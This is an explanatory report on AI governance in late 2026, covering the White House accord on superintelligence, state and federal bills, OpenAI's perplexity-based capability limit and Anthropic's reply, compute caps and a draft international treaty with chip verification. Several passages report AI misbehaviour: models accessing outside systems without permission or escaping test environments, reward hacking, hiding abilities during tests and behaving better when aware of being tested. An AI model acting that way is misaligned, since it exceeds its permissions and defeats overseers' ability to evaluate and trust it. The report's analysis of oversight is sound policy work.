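The accord has one page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It sets no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. The table matches these deadlines to the four layers, using the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

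| Layer | Next step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| The same controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
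| An independent committee of the board of directors | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

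The accord has no penalties and names nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The audits would also be narrow. An auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to read one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions, and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended even if one in a hundred is far too few. The minimum standards might fix this, but they are internal, and the companies do not have to adopt them until a month after they hire their auditors.

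Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who started on 31 December and took eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, would finish in mid-March 2027. The auditor would then report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for outside evaluators before the December deadlines were set, so the third layer probably requires more of the other four companies. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

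### Why the administration prefers audits to limits

The administration resists a slowdown mainly because of competition, above all with China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Trump's second administration has consistently tried to remove regulations that it thinks could make the United States lose the AI race. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said "we need to win" in an interview for Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

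If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the United States would lose some of its lead. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown that binds only American companies. It is a much weaker one to compulsory audits, which would take some staff time but need not delay training. The objection would not apply to a limit that China also kept, but Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

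Kupor also argues that rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. A law that named particular tests or amounts of computation could become outdated, but legislators can avoid this by requiring each company to write a safety plan, keep it up to date and follow it, which is roughly what several states have done.

According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that voluntary outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. Directors who learned from an auditor that an important control had failed could face lawsuits if they misled investors about it.

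Securities law gives the accord some force, but that law mainly protects investors. A company can often meet its obligations by disclosing a danger, and then carry on. According to Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its own share offering, so it has fewer duties to disclose risks than a listed company.

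A better argument for starting with audits is that companies and governments can begin them without agreeing on how much AI ability is too much, and that any later limit would need people who already know how to inspect an AI company. Amodei's plan starts with evaluators for similar reasons. The argument depends on a second step after the audits, and the accord does not commit anyone to one.

The administration is also divided. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It has 120 days, so it should finish around the end of January 2027. Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies. Trump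 has separately considered a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Political donations may also influence the administration's policy. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation alone does not explain the policy, since the administration already opposed AI regulation before then, and Amodei signed the same accord even though Trump's supporters often attack him.

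### When the government has gone further

The administration came close to requiring reviews in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government was considering an executive order on models with major security implications. The order would have required companies to show that such models were safe before releasing them. The order that Trump issued in June made the reviews voluntary, according to CSIS.

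The Commerce Department runs these reviews, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted leading models. A voluntary review can find a dangerous ability before release, but it gives officials no power to keep the model off the market. The review also comes too late to stop a company from using the model in its own research.

The government has used binding powers for a different purpose. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It did not need a new law to do this. The directive left Anthropic free to develop better models.

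### The bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate's fast route for passing bills works only if nobody objects, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for mandatory reviews.

The ordinary route is much slower. A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and it must also pass the House and get the president's signature. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so he might refuse to sign.

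Unlike the accord, a federal law could bind companies that had not signed anything, and federal officials could take companies to court for refusing a review. But mandatory reviews would slow development only if officials could also hold back a model that failed. If reviews were required only before public release, a company could keep using a failed model internally.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill.

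A ban on superintelligence alone could apply too late, because a developer would break it only by building the system the law was meant to prevent. A ban that also covered precursor traits would apply earlier. Judging by its title, the Reason article objects that such a ban would cover AI people already use. Legislators would find this hard to avoid, since precursor abilities are likely to be useful and to appear first in ordinary products. Supporters could reply that a bill meant to pause advanced development has to affect existing companies.

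The new department would be the natural enforcer, but Congress would first have to create it. The most recent cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened about eighteen months after the attacks of September 2001, and it was mostly a merger of existing agencies. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a department that took that long would open too late. It would also have little power over a developer working in China.

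In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, and described it as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would more directly target the danger that worries some people inside the companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Giella reports.

A narrower ban would still need a clear boundary. If the law forbade only research that AI did entirely by itself, a company could keep a few people involved and continue to speed up its research, as Anthropic already has. If it forbade all use of AI in AI research, programmers would lose tools they rely on daily. Either version would require inspectors who could see how a company used its models internally.

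### State laws and the legislators' appeal

California, New York and Illinois already have binding laws on frontier AI. CSIS compared these laws and other proposals up to June 2026 and found that they share four duties. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models for dangerous abilities and take steps to reduce the risks. The laws mainly concern disasters that would cause more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

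State attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws against large developers. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in that much revenue roughly every five minutes. The bad publicity from a case might worry them more than the fine.

None of the three laws limits the pace of development. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed a requirement for outside evaluations from their bills before they became law. Illinois kept that requirement, so its law mandates something similar to what the six companies promised voluntarily in the White House accord.

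The administration objects that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow, but if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, it would remove some of the few binding duties that frontier developers have in the United States.

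Five of the legislators behind these laws have concluded that legislation may be too slow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, arguing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties could verify it. The legislators published the statement on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay.

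Unlike the White House accord, the state legislators' framework would limit the pace of development. It would last until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. The legislators did not explain how to measure this, and companies could disagree about it for years. Outside assessors could report a violation, but nobody would have the power to punish it. A negotiated pact would also be risky for companies because state legislators cannot protect them from federal antitrust law.

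Bores and colleagues expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They wanted the companies to act in the meantime, and did not present the framework as a substitute for government action. The White House accord came less than four weeks later, which suggests that a government can act quickly when its demands are small.

### What Americans think about the pace of AI

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast.

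In a poll from 17 to 20 September, Reuters/Ipsos asked more directly about a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

These answers do not show which measures people would support. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be satisfied with audits, or might want Sanders's ban. Others might like the idea of a slowdown but not trust the government to run one. Support could also fall if pollsters mentioned that a slowdown might delay medical treatments or let China get ahead, or rise if they described a limit that China would also follow.

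The polls also do not measure how much people care, and a politician can safely ignore a majority view if few people vote on it. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, though that share has probably risen since the hacking incidents of 2026.

Opposition to data centres is more immediate. Communities across the country have objected to their electricity demand, higher bills and other local effects, and Reuters described the backlash as a political problem for Republicans before the November elections. If local governments refused enough projects, they could slow the growth of computing power without any law on AI. But they could not choose which work received less computing power, and a company short of chips could still put research ahead of its customers.

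## OpenAI's proposed limit on capability and how a limit could be measured

The White House accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become, but OpenAI proposed one on 30 November 2026, two months after signing the accord. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for placing "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

AI companies would agree on these limits and could loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

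OpenAI would want a limit even if alignment research succeeded. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An AI that truly wanted people to stay in control might hold itself back, but people who could not understand it would struggle to confirm that it wanted this.

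Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure eight days earlier.

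### What perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

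The average inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of 1/8, about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64 on three tokens would also give a perplexity of 8, because one very low probability can offset two higher ones.

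Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, a model needs some grasp of the mathematics to predict the last line of a proof. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that perplexity does not measure success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still matches models' perceived performance in real use.

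The table gives some of OpenAI's scores on computer code that it kept out of training. The last column converts each score to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

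According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model scoring about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A government could therefore use perplexity as a warning that new abilities were coming, but not to tell whether they would include curing a disease or building a cyberweapon.

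Companies can compare scores only if they test their models on the same text. Code is often easier to predict than conversation, so a model tested on code may get a better score. The text also has to stay secret, because a model trained on it can predict it from memory.

Models also split text into tokens differently, which affects their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a total probability of 1/64. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total negative log-probability by the number of letters, which gives 0.35 per letter for both models. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for differences in how GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text.

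### How soon a limit would matter

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months, entering Pachocki's next range in early 2027. At the slower rate, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028.

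The faster rate comes from less than a year of data. OpenAI also admits that its sample of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. But if the curve is right, companies that wanted a first limit at 0.70 would have to agree on it within weeks.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The table shows some of Anthropic's figures, as given in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

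| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses look far lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic uses different text and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

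Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later and has produced much of the recent progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but GPT-4o scored 127 on AECI and o3 scored 149. At Anthropic's pace before October 2025, a 22-point gain would have taken about a year and a half.

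A limit on loss could block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an AECI score of 137, so a minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked it but allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change the last part of pretraining or train the model on a slightly different objective, then recover its ability with reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss, so a bad one would cost a company almost nothing.

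Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a capable model could score badly on perplexity. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. A milder version could also hide progress. If a model gave a probability of 1/2 to 99 of every 100 correct tokens and one in a million to the other, its log-perplexity would be 0.82 instead of 0.69, which would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Auditors could catch this trick by looking at individual tokens, but they might find it hard to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a real research choice.

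The third objection is that the limit could make models less safe. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably train smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than do the task as intended. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored worst on misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest scored best (2.67).

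That evidence is weak. Kaplan calls it preliminary, and the largest model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Since OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on monitoring, this is a good reason to limit pretraining too. Kaplan replies that the AI models used as monitors would also improve.

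Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on perplexity would be incomplete. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could then build better models despite the limit. They still support the proposal because companies could add to an imperfect standard later.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused algorithmic improvements, which would pile up during a pause that covered only large training runs. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They would therefore prefer a limit that also covered research on pretraining algorithms.

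### Why a fixed cap on computation does not stop progress

Proposals to limit AI often start by limiting computation. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI models. Better algorithms would weaken such limits, as they weaken the European Union's threshold.

Suppose a law limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP. Without the law, a developer at that level would increase its training computation 4.5-fold a year, Lifland's estimate of the usual rate. The table shows what happens at three rates of algorithmic progress.

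| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after two years under the cap | Time to make two years' normal progress under the cap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 4.7 years |
| 6.3-fold | 4 × 10^27 | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 3.3 years |

The cap slows progress, but by less than half in the last two rows. It could also stop slowing progress if AI sped up research. Two years of algorithmic progress in one year would multiply effective compute about 40-fold, more than the 28-fold yearly growth Lifland estimated without any cap. Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic may already be improving two to three times as fast as before.

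To hold effective compute at its starting level, legislators would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. Each cut would also restrict more developers who were far from the frontier but used less efficient methods.

This problem already affects the law in California and New York, which use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. On 4 December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10^25, even though this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

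backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But McCandlish said "most", and Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third of that. If so, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have blocked Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it, but would now allow an equally good model.

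### What else a limit could cap

Every quantity that a limit could cap leaves a company some way to keep advancing.

| Limit on | What it catches | How a company could comply and still advance | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per training run | Very large runs | Use better algorithms, or count later stages as separate runs | Cloud providers, or inspectors with chip records |
| Total computation for research | Experiments and reinforcement learning as well as large runs | Record research as customer service, or choose better experiments | Embedded evaluators who can see what the chips are doing |
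| Perplexity | Better pretrained models | Do more reinforcement learning, or make the score look worse | Evaluators with a secret text and access to the training code |
| Capabilities index | Gains from any stage of training | Hide a model's ability during tests | Evaluators with their own secret tests |
| Time horizon | Ability to finish long tasks alone | Divide long projects among many AI agents | A testing organisation such as METR |
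| Yearly change in any of these | Sudden acceleration | Keep advancing at the permitted rate, or report new models late | Evaluators who see each internal model when it is finished |

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan also argues that an index is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. That argument is less convincing for a model that a company keeps for its own research, since no customers would see the bad score.

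A company also has to finish training a model before anyone can measure its index score, whereas its loss is known after pretraining. And companies would all need to use the same index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses mostly internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

Time horizons are easier to explain to legislators, because they express ability as the length of a task. But the measurements are too imprecise to support an enforceable limit. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so nobody could have said whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. A limit on one model's horizon would also not cover a group of AI agents that finished a longer project together.

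Limiting how much capability can rise each year would avoid the argument about how much capability is too much, and would directly address the acceleration that worries Anthropic and OpenAI. The AECI score of Anthropic's best internal model rose 10.5 points between August and November. Under a limit of 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before October 2025, that gain would have taken more than eight months.

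Such a limit would be hard to check over short periods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost seven points wide, while a limit of 15 points a year would allow less than four points of growth each quarter. Evaluators might need most of a year to be confident that a company had exceeded the limit. A limit on the rate of change would also let capabilities keep growing, and two years of growth at 15 points a year would add more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

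*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recommends paying at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as to test scores. Both matter more directly to human control than a test score does. But METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not tell whether the company's overall speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3, so companies could not yet enforce a precise limit on AI's contribution.

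Total computation for research looks like the most practical thing to limit first. Evaluators would count how long chips spent on each kind of work, without having to judge how capable a model was. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. The evaluators would still have to decide what counts as research, since a company can use records of its work for customers to train its next model.

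The limit would have to be a fixed amount of computation rather than a share of the company's total. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts research from 64% of its computation to 19%. If its stock of chips later grew 3.4-fold, 19% would provide as much computation for research as 64% did before.

Even a limit that fixed the amount of computation for experiments would lose its effect as AI labour grew. In Cotra's formula, which gives labour and computation equal weight, cutting that computation from 64 units to 19 would slow algorithmic progress by about 45%. A 3.4-fold increase in research labour would offset the slowdown. Cotra estimates that AI may already have multiplied labour at Anthropic four- to ninefold, so the limit would have to be tightened regularly to keep progress slow.

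## A draft treaty to halt frontier AI and how compliance would be checked

OpenAI did not say who would check its proposed limit or what would happen to a company that broke it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, covers both points for governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty aims to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

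### What the treaty would ban

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for thirty days. Other countries could join, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

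The treaty would limit training by the number of operations (FLOP) it uses.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Submit code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

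The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below what frontier models use. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 300 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much computation will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms make each permitted run more capable. At Lifland's estimated rate of progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken more than 10^25 in August 2025, the date of the models they used as a guide. A government that adopted the treaty now would probably need a lower limit.

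A cap on training would not stop progress in algorithms, so the treaty would also ban some research. The ban would cover work on better AI chips and on ways to make general-purpose AI more capable, train it with much less computation, or train it outside monitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but argue that if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, people could eventually build dangerous AI on home computers. Progress can also be sudden, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself.

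Enforcement would begin with a complaint. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If there was credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the treaty was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, that member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to announce what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

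Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, and sketch a way to reach it in stages. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then set up secure hotlines, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods. The full treaty would come only in the fourth stage. The stages have no dates, but if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, two governments working at the usual pace of diplomacy would still be in the early stages.

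### Finding and counting chips

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Under the treaty, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be kept at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from those factories to a data centre. They would probably notice if a factory's output didn't match its customers' declarations, but they could miss chips from a factory they didn't know about. The companies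 already keep production and sales records, but no international body tracks the chips.

Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small clusters. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how quickly a cluster could reach each limit and when they expect authorities to have found clusters of that size.

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Authorities find it by |
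|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a site with 10,000 chips or more. To find sites with fewer than about 1,000, investigators would depend on sales records, informants and undercover operations. Under the timetable, they would find each cluster of 1,000 chips or fewer at about the time it could finish a banned training run, which leaves almost no room for delay. Better algorithms would shrink that margin. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 100 chips could do in 13 days what takes them 117 now. The treaty's 120-day deadline for countries to register every cluster above the limit is also optimistic, because its authors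 expect the smallest to take two years to find.

### What chip smuggling shows about enforcement

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have often evaded these rules. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips have probably reached China illegally. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* puts the value of the hardware at $2.5 billion. At the 2025 price of an H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, though servers contain other expensive parts.

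Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a news report published by Senator Banks's office (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes Huang's account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A treaty inspector could have treated that reluctance as grounds for a search, but Nvidia's main sanction was to refuse further sales.

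Huang said that chips are diverted after Nvidia sells them to computer makers, and that it is hard to know who ends up using them (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia has an interest in saying the problem lies elsewhere, but a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

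Export controls are in one way harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has no reason to help. If China had signed a treaty, its own police would be looking for unregistered chips. But a Chinese government that meant to cheat could start with chips the United States had failed to count. Even 100,000 H100s, the low end of the smuggling estimate, could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. They would be easy to spot in one place but much harder to find if they were spread across many sites.

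Chips that report their own location would help verify compliance. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of it. Nvidia has developed a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to use location signals, inspections or similar means to secure advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry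 Group's Doubts* (2026).

In early December, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government a year to impose the requirement. It also accepts "periodic" inspections, which might give a smuggler time to move the chips. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short notice to prevent the same problem. The bill's supporters concede in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office that no tool is foolproof.

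### Checking what the chips run

Even after finding every chip, inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing, because the treaty permits inference (running a finished model) but restricts training. They could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, require its operator to declare each job, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with current methods needs far more communication between chips than inference does.

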